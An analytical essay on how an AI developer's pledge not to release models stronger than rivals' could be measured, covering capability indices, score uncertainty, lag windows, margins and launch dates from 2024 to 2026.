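Epoch AI's *Methodology* now describes the index as a combination of item response theory, a technique from educational testing, and Bayesian modelling. Epoch has therefore probably changed how it fits the numbers since 2025, though it still estimates model capability and benchmark difficulty. Because it estimates these together, a new result for one model can shift the scores of others. Epoch also requires at least four benchmark results before it scores a model. Some of these may come from the developer,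 which can pick flattering ones. Epoch counters this with its own tests and independent leaderboards, but those results take time. A company that must decide whether its next launch would exceed a rival's model will not yet have a score for its own.

### Overlapping intervals

Epoch publishes a 90 per cent interval with almost every score. To calculate it, Epoch refits the index to 500 bootstrap samples, which are random redraws of the data in which some results appear more than once and others drop out. The interval is roughly the range left after discarding the highest and lowest 5 per cent of the refitted scores. It reflects the uncertainty that comes from which results the index happens to contain, but not the possibility that the benchmarks measure the wrong things.

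Three models took the lead in succession in the winter and spring of 2024–25. OpenAI's o1 scores 142.7 (interval 140.9 to 143.7), Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 144.6 (142.6 to 147.3), and OpenAI's o3 scores 147.1 (145.3 to 148.5). Gemini 2.5 Pro's interval overlaps both of the others, but o1's and o3's do not overlap. The data therefore clearly support the progress from o1 to o3, though each of the two steps is less certain.

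Overlapping intervals do not prove that two models are tied. Many of the same benchmarks feed into every model's score, so a redraw that favours reasoning models can raise several scores at once, and errors that models share cancel out when one is compared with another. Even if the errors were independent and followed a bell curve, the published intervals would imply about an 88 per cent chance that Gemini 2.5 Pro was really ahead of o1, and about a 92 per cent chance that o3 was ahead of Gemini. Shared errors would raise those chances, but they would fall if errors pushed two models' scores in opposite directions, for instance if a redraw with more coding tests favoured one company and hurt the other. The proper check is to count the refits in which one model ranks above the other, but Epoch's table does not give these counts.

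The launch of Claude 3 Opus started the argument over Anthropic's promise. On the same assumption of independence, the chance that the model was ahead of GPT-4 on this index in early 2024 is close to even, at about 54 per cent.

Comparisons with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are easier because Epoch fixes their scores at 130 and 150 in every refit. The interval around another model's score is therefore also an interval for its distance from either of them. Four of the handovers in Epoch's table involve one of these two models. Only o1-mini's lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet is clear, because o1-mini's interval starts at 133.0. The interval for GPT-4o, which Claude 3.5 Sonnet displaced, reaches 130.7. The interval for o3-pro, which GPT-5 displaced, reaches 151.3, so o3-pro must have ranked above GPT-5 in at least one refit in 20. GPT-5 Pro replaced GPT-5, but its interval runs from 148.9 to 152.5,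 which includes GPT-5's score.

### From points to weeks

Epoch estimates that the record rises by 14 points a year, or one point about every 26 days, so these errors can be converted into time. For the leaders of 2025, the interval usually extends about two points on each side of the score, which equals 52 days of progress (just over seven weeks). The median stay at the top was 48 days, about as long as the record takes to rise by the error in a typical leader's score. By mid-2026 the error was larger. Claude Fable 5's interval extends more than three points on each side of its score, which equals nearly 12 weeks of progress.

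Ho and colleagues similarly converted a gap in scores into time in 2025. The ten best models at that point, from companies including OpenAI, Google and xAI, were within about 0.2 raw units of one another, and the record was rising by 0.55 units a year. They concluded that the companies were probably a few months apart.

The rate is uncertain too. Ho and colleagues estimate it at between 0.45 and 0.67 raw units a year, so one point on today's scale represents 23 to 34 days of progress. Before reasoning models, scores rose 6 points a year, so one point took two months. A more basic problem, according to the essay *General capability*, is that the spacing of the index, like that of an IQ scale, depends on the assumptions of the statistical model. A step from 130 to 140 may therefore not be the same increase in ability as one from 150 to 160. Converting points into weeks partly avoids this problem,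 because it uses only the pace at which scores have recently risen. But the conversion can't show how much better a model is for a customer, or how much more dangerous it is.

For a single handover, the index can therefore show that a company is three months ahead, but not that it is two weeks ahead. A one-point gap on launch day is weak evidence, whether a critic uses it to accuse a company of leading or the company uses it to claim that it is behind. Any margin or lag window measured in points or weeks has to allow for this imprecision.

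### Better on average, or better at something

All this assumes that capability is one quantity. Ho and colleagues said it is not, but they adopted the assumption for simplicity and checked how well a single number predicted actual scores. It did fairly well, accounting for about 81 per cent of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 results. The prediction errors differed by company. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing software, and worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images, while Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. An analysis by Greg Burnham, which Ho and colleagues cite, found that the main pattern left after general ability was "Claudiness", meaning strong coding with weaker vision and mathematics. Ho and colleagues also thought their benchmarks leaned towards mathematics and reasoning, which may partly explain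 why Anthropic never led the index in 2025.

If companies have different strengths, a rule against exceeding rivals can mean at least three things. It can forbid launching a model that is better than rivals' models at everything, better on average, or better at even one thing.

A ban on models that are better than their rivals at everything would stop almost no one, since a model could lead in nine abilities out of ten and still pass. Banning any model that is better at even one thing would stop almost everyone, partly by chance. If two equal models are compared on six independent tests with no ties, each has a 63 in 64 chance of coming out ahead on at least one. More tests would raise that chance, so a company would become more likely to be found in breach whenever somebody published a new one.

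An average avoids both extremes, but when there are several rivals, a model can have the highest average without leading in any ability. Suppose one rival scores 80 in coding and 60 in mathematics, and another scores 60 and 80. A new model that scores 78 in both trails the best rival in each ability, yet its average is eight points above either of theirs. Customers could already buy a model at least as good in either ability, but not one this good in both.

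In practice, a new model can be better than its rivals on average without being better on every test. In *How GPT-5.2 stacks up against Gemini 3.0 and Claude Opus 4.5*, Buntz (2025) compared the figures that the companies reported in December 2025. OpenAI's best version of GPT-5.2 led by a wide margin on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, with 54.2 per cent against 45.1 for Google's best model. Google led on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions, by 41.0 to 36.6, and Anthropic led on SWE-bench Verified by less than a point. GPT-5.2 was ahead of both rivals on average, according to Epoch's index.

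A new model can also match a rival on average while being well ahead in particular skills. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 tied at 53 on Artificial Analysis' index, but a customer buying coding or security work would not have considered them equal. Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1*, which kept only tests run under comparable conditions, put Astra ahead by 12 points on scientific work at a computer terminal and Fable ahead by nearly eight on Humanity's Last Exam. In cybersecurity, OpenAI said Astra was state of the art and rated it Critical on its own risk scale.

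Epoch's separate scores for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity show some of these differences. A model might have a mathematics score of 160 and a general score of 155. The cybersecurity score includes many tests that the general index leaves out, so a company's new model could be much better at hacking than its previous one but have almost the same general score.

### Who chooses the weights

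The September tie between Fable 5.1 and Astra depended on which version of the Artificial Analysis index was current. According to TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı*, Artificial Analysis used three versions within about a week. Fable 5.1 led by 66 to 61 on the first and by 57 to 55 on the second, and the two tied at 53 on the third. Artificial Analysis had changed the tests while the models stayed the same. It dropped GPQA Diamond because top models had nearly exhausted it, and it added or updated other tests, including AutomationBench, which covers business workflows, and Terminal-Bench, which covers command-line software tasks. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Astra led on the new Terminal-Bench by 59 per cent to 52.

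Even Astra's progress over OpenAI's previous flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, depended on the version. OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks* relayed an early assessment that the two models had similar general performance. After the revisions, Astra was six points ahead.

Artificial Analysis had good reasons for the changes, which included raising the share of private test material from 20 to 45 per cent to make it harder for developers to train on the answers. But the revisions closed a five-point gap, which is larger than the three points that Artificial Analysis had reported between the best models of the three leading companies in July. If a company promised not to exceed its rivals on this index, a change to the test could therefore put it in breach even if no one released a model.

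The November 2026 launches show the same problem. Artificial Analysis scored GPT-6.2 Astra three points below Claude Fable 5.2 on its index and announced that OpenAI now had the number two model, while the Polish site Tabletowo announced that OpenAI had regained the lead. Tabletowo's *OpenAI odzyskuje prowadzenie. GPT-6.2 imponuje wynikami* listed the following results, which agree with OpenAI's published claims where the two can be compared.

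| Benchmark | Type of work | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' Last Exam | Multi-step professional work | 72.8% | 78.3% |
| AutomationBench | Business workflows | 51.4% | 52.4% |
| BenchCAD Core | 3D parts from drawings | 83.5% | 82.5% |
| FrontierCode | Changes to software | 45.6% | 44.2% |
| Harvey LAB-AA | Legal work | 7.2% | 15.0% |
| Terminal-Bench Science | Scientific work in a terminal | 73.3% | 77.1% |

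Astra leads on four of the six, and a plain average of the column puts it 2.6 points ahead. Much of the disagreement with the index comes from the choice of tests. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* divides the weight equally among knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge, using nine tests. These exclude Agents' Last Exam and Harvey LAB-AA, on which Astra has its largest leads. Neither selection is wrong, and the index includes tests of factual recall and long office projects that Tabletowo's list lacks.

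Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* gives Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 53.9 per cent on AutomationBench, above both models in the table. GPT-6.2 Astra therefore beat Anthropic's best public model on that test but did not lead all its rivals.

The nine tasks missing from Fable's score on Agents' Last Exam cannot explain Astra's lead. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) gives the total as 122 tasks. If all tasks count equally, full marks on the missing nine would have raised Fable's score only to about 74.8 per cent, still 3.5 points behind Astra. OpenAI also ran Astra at its second-highest effort setting and Fable at its highest, which if anything favoured Fable. Astra's lead on this test looks real, and so does Fable's lead on the index.

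### Effort, speed and price

A model can have several scores, because many recent models have effort settings that let the user choose how long they work on a problem, and results improve with more work. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* lists that one release as five models. The cheapest costs $1.42 per task and takes 3.6 minutes, while the strongest costs $6.24 and takes about 22 minutes. A company could say that its new model matched a rival at medium effort and omit the results at maximum effort.

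The comparison should use the strongest setting that outside users can buy, because that setting determines the public frontier. This is also the cautious choice, since anyone who wants to misuse a model will choose that setting. Ho and colleagues left speed and price out of their method.

Price still matters when two models' scores match. In September Astra equalled Fable 5.1's score at $3.26 per task, against $7.63 for Fable 5.1. This was a match by the definition above, but a customer could get the same score for less than half the price, and Anthropic had as much reason to respond as if it had fallen a few points behind. The price difference was larger in November, when GPT-6.2 Sol, OpenAI's cheaper model, scored 73.0 per cent on Agents' Last Exam at $1.32 per task and Fable 5.2 scored 72.8 per cent at $60.05.

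If the rule counted price, however, it would treat almost every launch as a lead, because companies regularly release models that match older ones at a lower price. It would then forbid the launches that matching is supposed to permit. It is better to leave price out of the test and accept that a model that only matches its rivals can still put heavy pressure on them.

### Comparing only the dangerous abilities

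During the Claude 3 dispute, one commenter distinguished between leading on benchmark scores and being the most dangerous model. This suggests a way to shorten the list of abilities to compare. If the rule is meant to prevent harm, a company could compare its model with its rivals' only on dangerous skills, such as breaking into computers or helping to make biological weapons. A lead of any size in other skills, such as drafting contracts, would not break the rule.

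The proposal's short list makes a lead by chance less likely, and developers already test for several of the abilities on it before a launch. But the tests stop distinguishing between models at the highest levels of ability, where the comparison matters most. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of attacks on software, and OpenAI acknowledged that the test could not measure anything higher. A later model that was twice as good would also score 100 per cent and count as a match.

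Safeguards also make it hard to choose which products to compare. Anthropic describes Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 as the same underlying model. Fable, which any paying subscriber can use, has strong protections against misuse, while Mythos is for organisations that Anthropic approves for security or biomedical work. OpenAI has similarly restricted GPT-6 Cyber, which found 81 previously unknown serious flaws in the Firefox browser during testing, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Comparing only public products would miss the most dangerous abilities the companies have released to anyone, but comparing the underlying models would ignore safeguards that may work.

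Dangerous abilities develop along with the rest. A single general score predicts most benchmark results fairly well, so a company that makes its models better at ordinary software work will probably make them better at finding and exploiting software flaws too.

The larger difficulty is still the effect on rivals, which respond to whatever wins customers. Gemini 3 set off OpenAI's "code red", and this didn't require anyone to believe that the model was dangerous. A company whose rule compared only dangerous abilities could provoke the same response by releasing a much better coding assistant, without breaking the rule.

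## How long a delay makes a launch a follow, and counted from which date

Comparing scores on launch day treats a model that comes out six days after a rival's in the same way as one that comes out a year later. A rule meant to make a company wait needs an older target: the best model that rivals had released some weeks or months before. A launch of capability c at time t then counts as following if

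c ≤ F(t − w) + m

and as leading otherwise. Here c is the new model's score on an agreed index, and t is the day it comes out. F gives the highest score among the models that rivals had released by a particular date, leaving out the company's own. The lag window, w, sets how far back to look, so F(t − w) is the rivals' best as it stood that long before the launch. The margin, m, is the excess that still counts as a match. With a window of zero, the formula is the launch-day comparison again.

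Suppose the rivals' best rises steadily by g points a year. With w in years, it stood gw points lower at the start of the window than on launch day, and the condition becomes

c ≤ F(t) − gw + m

Lengthening the window therefore lowers the ceiling by g times the added time. Epoch AI estimates g at 14 points a year for the period since reasoning models appeared. At that rate, a seven-week window lowers the ceiling by 1.9 points, a three-month window by 3.5 and a one-year window by 14.

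The window and the margin have opposite effects, and they cancel when m equals gw. With a margin of two points, roughly the error in a leading model's score in 2025, they cancel at a window of 52 days. A company that used this margin with a seven-week window would therefore be free to release a model that scored almost exactly the same as the one its best rival was selling that day.

A window fixed in months becomes stricter when progress speeds up. Epoch AI separately estimated that progress ran at about 8 points a year on its index before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards. A company that adopted a one-year window at the start of 2024 would have expected to stay six to eight points behind its rivals, and would now have to stay about twice as far behind. The pace may have risen again. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that the best public models from OpenAI and Anthropic both scored about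 174 on the index in late November 2026. Extending Epoch's trend line to that week gives 168.6, with a 90 per cent range from 165.0 to 174.7, so 174 is high but still consistent with the existing trend.

The formula also needs a small fix, because it can count a launch as a lead when the public frontier has not moved. OpenAI's GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, scored slightly lower than GPT-5, which the company already sold. But it scored 2.7 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best rival model at the time, so the formula counts it as a lead. A workable rule would let a company release any model no stronger than one it already sells.

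### Six launches under four windows

The table shows how far each launch exceeded F(t − w), in points on Epoch's index. A launch counts as a follow if this figure is no larger than the margin. The last column gives the longest window for which the launch still counts as a follow, assuming a margin of two points.

| Launch | No window | Seven weeks | Three months | One year | Longest window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
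| Claude 3 Opus, 4 March 2024 | +0.3 | +0.3 | +0.3 | about +14 | 356 days |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 20 June 2024 | +1.2 | +2.4 | +3.8 | +3.8 | 38 days |
| Gemini 3 Pro, 18 November 2025 | +2.8 | +3.1 | +3.1 | +16.4 | none |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 | −3.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | +13.3 | 109 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | −0.1 | −0.1 | +4.7 | +12.3 | 79 days |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, 17 November 2026 | about 0 | probably leads | about +12 | about +27 | 8 to 20 days |

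With the two-point margin, five of the six launches follow if there is no window, three follow at seven weeks, two at three months and none at a year. Only Gemini 3 Pro gets the same verdict in all four cases. With a margin of zero, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet would lead under every window, but the other verdicts in the table would not change.

The age of the oldest rival model that is about as good is a better guide to whether a company waited than the gap between two launches. Claude Opus 4.5 came out six days after Gemini 3 Pro, but it was level with GPT-5, which had been on sale for 109 days. It therefore counts as a follow under a three-month test, even with Gemini 3 Pro left out.

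The judgment of GPT-6.2 Astra depends much more on whether a recent rival counts. Astra came out eight days after Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index against Astra's 62. Zvi noted in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that the top models all scored 62 when Fable ran one effort setting below its maximum. At either setting, Astra was at best level with Fable on launch day. If a rival must be at least nine days old to count, Fable is excluded and Astra leads the best remaining rival, Gemini 4 Carbon, which scored 60. Gemini had been out for 20 days when Astra launched, but for most of that time only selected users had access.

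The other figures for Astra are rougher because they depend on the assumption that Parekh's tie at 174 refers to Astra and Fable 5.2, the two companies' newest flagships, and on a comparison of that score with an earlier edition of Epoch's table. The seven-week verdict is based on Claude Opus 5.5, a September release that ranked below Carbon on the Artificial Analysis index.

### Where a number for the window could come from

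If launches are a concern because they make rivals hurry, the window for counting a later launch as a follow should last at least as long as rivals take to react to the first one. After that, a second model of equal strength gives them little new reason to hurry. OpenAI's "code red" is the best-documented case of such a reaction. Kahn (2025) reported that Google's progress in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, surprised people who thought developers had largely exhausted that approach, and that some speculated the progress had caught OpenAI off guard. Even so, OpenAI released GPT-5.2 within 23 days of Gemini 3.

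Those 23 days show how fast a company can finish a model it has nearly built, but building one from the start takes far longer. A launch that comes after a shorter gap may not be a reaction. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 a week after Anthropic's latest model, as Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026) pointed out, but two companies that each launch every couple of months will often release models in neighbouring weeks by chance.

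A window as long as a development cycle would give a stronger guarantee, because a follower could then have started work after seeing the rival's model. Nobody outside the companies knows how long a cycle is. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly released new models in their main series six to twelve weeks apart in 2026, but a company can work on several models at once, so each may take much longer than that to develop. Choosing a window on this basis also demands more than the matching rule does, because the rule doesn't limit private training. Under the rule, a company that finishes an equal model early and holds it back for three months has waited three months, regardless of when it started work.

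Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone can download and run the models. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best of these models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. That lag is an attractive basis for a window, because nobody can recall a model once it is free to download, and another company that sells an equally strong one adds little to the danger.

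The lag varies a good deal around the average. DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from a Chinese company, came out in January 2025 and was stronger than any closed model sold before o1, which had appeared 34 days earlier. The lag also looks longer when measured in points. Epoch put the average gap in 2026 at eight points, which would take about seven months to cover at the usual 14 points a year. The record had risen unusually fast, by more than 11 points between October 2025 and April 2026, so a four-month delay left the open models further behind than usual. A company that adopted this lag as its standard would have to choose between four months and eight points.

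The time society needs to adapt is mostly an argument for slowing the leader, which a lag window for followers cannot do. The need to adapt begins when the first company releases a capability, and people are already dealing with it by the time a follower arrives. A second supplier may widen access or have weaker safeguards, which is a reason for some delay. Some people would prefer a window long enough for software makers to fix the flaws a new model can find, for schools and employers to change their practices, or for governments to pass laws. Some of this takes years, and a two-year window would keep a company 28 points behind.

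A waiting period could also end when safety work reaches a set point. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) reports a proposal of this kind from OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki in November 2026. He wanted developers to agree on limits that they would not cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone. Unlike a fixed number of weeks, this ties the delay to the reason for it. But Pachocki left open what the milestone is, how to measure it and who would verify it, so it would be harder to check than a fixed period such as four months.

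The evidence on response times supports a minimum delay of three or four weeks. The best-supported longer delay is the open-weight lag, although a company that waited that long would fall between four and five points behind at the usual pace. With a four-month window and a two-point margin, only one of the six launches, Claude 3 Opus, would count as a follow.

### Nine days short of a year

Any exact window is open to the objection that no single day marks the change from leading to following. If a launch 48 days after a rival's is a lead, it is hard to see how one more day could make it a follow, and the same is true of each day after that.

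The objection matters in practice because the frontier rises in steps. Claude 3 Opus came out 356 days after GPT-4, so a one-year window excludes GPT-4 from the comparison by nine days. Without GPT-4, the best available comparison in Epoch's table is a version of GPT-3.5 from a few months later, which scores almost 14 points less than Opus. If Opus had come out nine days later, the excess would have been 0.3 points instead of about 14. Claude Fable 5 came out 47 days after GPT-5.5 Pro, two days short of a seven-week window. It scored 0.8 points more than GPT-5.5 Pro, but 3.9 points more than the best OpenAI model that was at least seven weeks old.

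The usual reply is that many useful rules draw arbitrary lines, such as voting ages and speed limits. With a fixed line, people know in advance what they may do and don't have to argue about each case. Companies would no doubt launch on the first permitted day, but that hardly matters if the window is roughly the right length, because they would still have waited nearly as long as intended.

This reply works only if somebody sets the line before the launch. A company that picks its window afterwards can choose whichever column of the table above suits it. The reply is also weaker when one day changes the verdict by 14 points, because most arbitrary lines separate cases that differ only slightly.

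A sliding scale would remove the jumps. A rival's model would count in full once it reached the age w. Before then, it would count for its score minus g(w − a), where a is its age in years and g is the frontier's pace in points a year. With a one-year window and a pace of 14 points a year, GPT-4 would have lost about a third of a point for being nine days too young, and Claude 3 Opus's excess would have been 0.7 points. If the frontier rises steadily, this version is exactly as strict as the simple one, because a newer model's higher score is offset by a larger deduction. The drawback is that it requires an estimate of g, and Epoch's estimates of the pace have differed by period and method.

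### Small steps that add up

The margin also causes trouble when companies keep overtaking each other. Suppose two companies take turns, and every seven weeks one of them releases a model 1.9 points better than the last leader. Each gain is within the measurement error. With a two-point margin and no window, every launch counts as a match, and both companies can truthfully say that they have never led. Yet in a year, about seven and a half such launches add up to about 14 points, the difference between GPT-4o (128.8) and o1 (142.7).

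Something like this happened in early 2024. Claude 3 Opus, the April GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each raised the record by between 0.3 and 1.2 points, for a total of 3.8 points in 16 weeks. Small steps have mattered less over the longer run. Nine of the 17 records between GPT-4 and Claude Fable 5 were gains of less than two points, and together they contributed only 8.4 points of the total rise of 36.3. Most of the rise came from launches that would have met a two-point margin over the existing record.

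A window limits the accumulation if every company obeys the rule. With a margin of m points and a window of length w, a launch can score at most m points above the best model that was already public w earlier. The public frontier can therefore rise by at most m points in any period of length w, so its highest sustainable speed is m/w. A two-point margin with a three-month window allows about 8 points a year, which is Epoch's estimate of the pace before April 2024. A one-year window lowers the limit to 2 points a year, and a margin of zero prevents the frontier from rising at all.

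The same two-point margin with a seven-week window allows about 15 points a year, slightly more than the actual pace since late 2024. A rule with these numbers would have spread out the largest jumps, such as o1-mini and o1, but it might not have reduced the average rate of progress. Any company that wants the rule to slow the field therefore has to choose the margin and the window together, because the pace the rule allows depends on both.

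If one company follows the rule and its rivals do not, this limit disappears, because each rival launch raises the next ceiling. A company acting alone could keep a running total of its excesses and stop when the total reached a set limit. Based on launch-day scores, Anthropic's total would have risen by 1.5 points between March and June 2024.

### When the clock starts

The windows above start on the day a model became generally available, as closely as Epoch's table records it. By then, the developer may have finished training the model months earlier, used it internally, announced it and given it to a few customers. The window could start from any of these dates, and the choice can affect whether a launch counts as a follow as much as the window's length does.

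OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, according to the model's system card, and spent the next seven months testing and adjusting it. Claude 3 Opus came out a year and a half after training ended, so Anthropic's launch passes the one-year test if the delay is counted from that date. It fails by nine days if the delay is counted from GPT-4's public launch in March 2023. It also passes if restricted release counts, because Microsoft had been running an early version of GPT-4 in a limited preview of Bing since February 2023, although neither company confirmed this until the public launch.

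The date when training ends best reflects who was technically first, but rivals and customers usually learn it only if the developer chooses to reveal it. Training also has no clear end when a company keeps refining a model for months. The date when internal use begins is similarly unclear, since employees may try many versions before one becomes a product.

### Unreleased models that are ahead

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI gave outsiders an unusually direct view of a model stronger than anything it sold. In the essay "Perplexity and Intelligence", Pachocki published the company's internal measurements of its base models, which have been through pretraining but have not yet learned to follow instructions or reason at length. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* explains that the measurements use a fixed sample of company code that OpenAI kept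 out of the training data.

The measure is log-perplexity, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave each correct next token (a word or piece of a word). Lower scores are better. With natural logarithms, the usual choice, a score of 0.76 means the model gave the correct tokens a geometric average probability of about 47 per cent.

Parekh read the scores from OpenAI's chart as about 0.78 for GPT-6 Astra, about 0.76 for GPT-6.2 Astra and about 0.73 for an unreleased model. GPT-6.2 Astra came 75 days after GPT-6 Astra and 131 days after GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored about 0.83. At those rates, the 0.03 gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and the unreleased model equals two to four months of progress. This estimate is crude because the scores are approximate, and an error of 0.01 would change it a lot.

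It is also only an estimate of progress in pretraining. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi observed that the chart shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although they were released nearly three years apart. GPT-5.2 scores 27 points higher on Epoch's index, mostly because of later stages of training that log-perplexity doesn't measure. Zvi also reported the researcher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the graph might be an artefact of the measurement, and OpenAI's admission that the test sample was small. The unreleased model predicts text better, but the chart doesn't show how much better a finished product based on it would be.

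If a rival's unreleased models counted towards F, the matching rule would permit much more. Suppose OpenAI's internal lead is two to four months in general capability. Anthropic could then release a model two to four points above anything on sale and still claim to be following, and OpenAI could say the same if Anthropic had a similar model in private. Each would be matching the other's unreleased models while the public frontier rose. LawrenceC's defence of Claude 3 likewise relied partly on what OpenAI was probably holding back.

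Counting from the end of training would at least require a way to compare private models, and a first attempt exists. Microsoft tested its MAI-2 Base on OpenAI's sample and reported a score of 0.819, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Such scores are generally not comparable between companies, as Microsoft's AI chief says in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, but these two are because both companies split text into tokens in the same way. Zvi called on Anthropic and Google to publish their own scores, but thought legal restrictions after Anthropic's stock market listing might prevent Anthropic from doing so before mid-December.

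Pachocki acknowledged that publishing the numbers gives competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. A rival that learns it is four months behind may hurry as much as one that has just lost customers to a better product, so a rule that relied on such disclosures would create some of the pressure it was meant to prevent.

### Announced, restricted and on sale

Announcements are public, so they are easier to date than the end of training, but they can come long before a product. Epoch lists OpenAI's o3 as published on 20 December 2024 and released on 16 April 2025, 117 days later. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in between. Going by release dates, Gemini took the record from o1 by two points. If announcements count, it was more than two points behind o3, which OpenAI had announced 101 days earlier. That comparison uses the score of the o3 version released in April, and the December version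 may have been different. A company can announce a level of capability before outsiders can check it, so announcements are a poor basis for a test that compares scores.

Restricted releases are harder to dismiss, because some customers have the model. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 Pro on 23 April 2026, it was 5.8 points ahead of Claude Opus 4.7, the best Anthropic model on general sale. Anthropic had given Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners earlier that month. If Mythos Preview was about as strong as Claude Fable 5, its successor for general use, GPT-5.5 Pro was slightly behind the best model any outside customer had. In that case, counting restricted releases would change OpenAI's launch from one of the clearest leads of the year to a follow.

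Nobody can confirm that condition, because Mythos Preview has no score on Epoch's index. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, explains that outsiders also could not independently evaluate Claude Mythos 5, a later restricted model, because Anthropic did not release it publicly. The public version, Fable 5, was awkward to test too. Its safeguards sent about 8 per cent of the tasks in the Artificial Analysis index to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so evaluators had to choose between scoring the model itself and scoring the product that customers received.

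General availability avoids most of these problems, although it does not always happen on a single day. Quartz (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 went first to paying ChatGPT users because API access, which lets other software use the model, needed different safeguards. OpenAI opened the API the next day. It released GPT-6 Astra to some organisations first and promised paying users access over the following days. Gaps this short make little difference when the window is months long.

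A model's withdrawal can also affect whether a rival's launch counts as leading or following. Zvi recounts in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that the US government forced Anthropic to make Fable 5 unavailable three days after its release, when somebody told the company about a way round its safeguards. Until Anthropic restored access, its best public model was Claude Opus 4.8. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released broadly in July, scored 1.4 points below Fable 5 and 3.3 above Opus 4.8. If OpenAI had launched a model of that strength during the suspension, it would have followed Anthropic if Fable 5 still counted and led if it did not. It is sensible to count only the days on which customers could use a model, leaving out any suspension.

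A company must also use the same kind of date for its own launch as for its rivals'. Gemini 4 Carbon led on the Artificial Analysis index if counted from its restricted release, but it was a follow if counted from its general release, because Fable 5.2 had apparently come out a day earlier. A company that mixed the two could count a rival's model from its restricted release and its own from its general release, which would overstate how long it had waited after the rival's launch.

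The United States faced a similar choice over patents. Until March 2013, it gave priority to the first person to invent something. When two applicants claimed the same invention, they argued over laboratory notebooks and witnesses' memories to show who had thought of it earlier and who had worked on it diligently. The America Invents Act of 2011 replaced this system with one that gave priority to the first inventor to file an application, as nearly every other country already did. A filing date is on the public record, though it may be unfair to someone who invented earlier but filed later.

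Like a patent's filing date, a model's general availability date is easier to verify than the date its training ended. But while patent applicants had a reason to claim early dates for their own work, a company under a matching rule has a reason to claim them for its rivals' work. It also has less access to the evidence, because its rivals hold the training records.

By release date, OpenAI went first in 2022, and Anthropic gets no credit for having Claude ready before ChatGPT. In a patent dispute, an inventor who finished first but filed second could reasonably call that unfair. Under a matching rule, it is the intended result, because a company that finishes first and releases second has held back as the rule requires.

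## What a company knows of a rival's coming launch

A frontier model takes many months to build, so a company that wants to match its rivals must choose how strong to make its next model before it can see theirs. It would naturally aim for the level it expects the best rival model to reach by launch day. But even if its forecasts are unbiased and it hits this target exactly, it will exceed its rivals about half the time.

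Suppose the company expects its rivals' best model to score 170 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and its forecasts are as likely to be too high as too low. If it releases a model that scores 170, it has an even chance of exceeding the rivals' real best. To reduce that chance it must aim lower, and the larger its usual forecasting errors, the lower it must aim. Assume that these errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of three points, so about two forecasts in three fall within three points of the truth. One forecast in ten will then be too high by more than 1.28 standard deviations, or 3.8 points. A company that accepts a 10 per cent risk of exceeding its rivals would therefore aim for about 166, giving up 3.3 months of progress at the usual pace of 14 points a year. If a lead of up to two points were acceptable, it could aim 1.8 points low and give up about seven weeks.

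The three-point error is an assumption, and the real error depends on the period. In August 2025, extending Epoch's trend from GPT-5 to mid-November would have predicted a record of about 154, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.1. In June 2024, a similar forecast from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at the slower pace of the time, would have predicted 131 or 132 for mid-September, but OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6 because reasoning models had changed the trend.

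Developers also can't be sure of their own model's score until it is finished. If this uncertainty adds an independent error with a standard deviation of two points, the combined standard deviation is 3.6 (the square root of 3² + 2²). The company would then have to aim 4.6 points low, about four months behind.

Instead of aiming low, the company could aim for the expected level and hold the model back if it turns out too strong. With a standard deviation of three points, a model that overshoots does so by 2.4 points on average, and rivals would need about two months to catch up. The company earns nothing from the finished model during that time, so it has a strong incentive to find out when rivals will launch and how strong their models will be.

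### How news of a launch gets out

Some information about a rival's coming launch is public. Companies announce conferences months ahead and often announce models before anyone can use them. Journalists report what they learn from internal memos and employees. Developers also test unreleased models under false names on Chatbot Arena, where regular visitors try to work out who made them. OpenAI tested a version of GPT-4o there as "im-also-a-good-gpt2-chatbot" in the week before its launch. The names of coming models sometimes appear in an app's code or a cloud provider's billing data.

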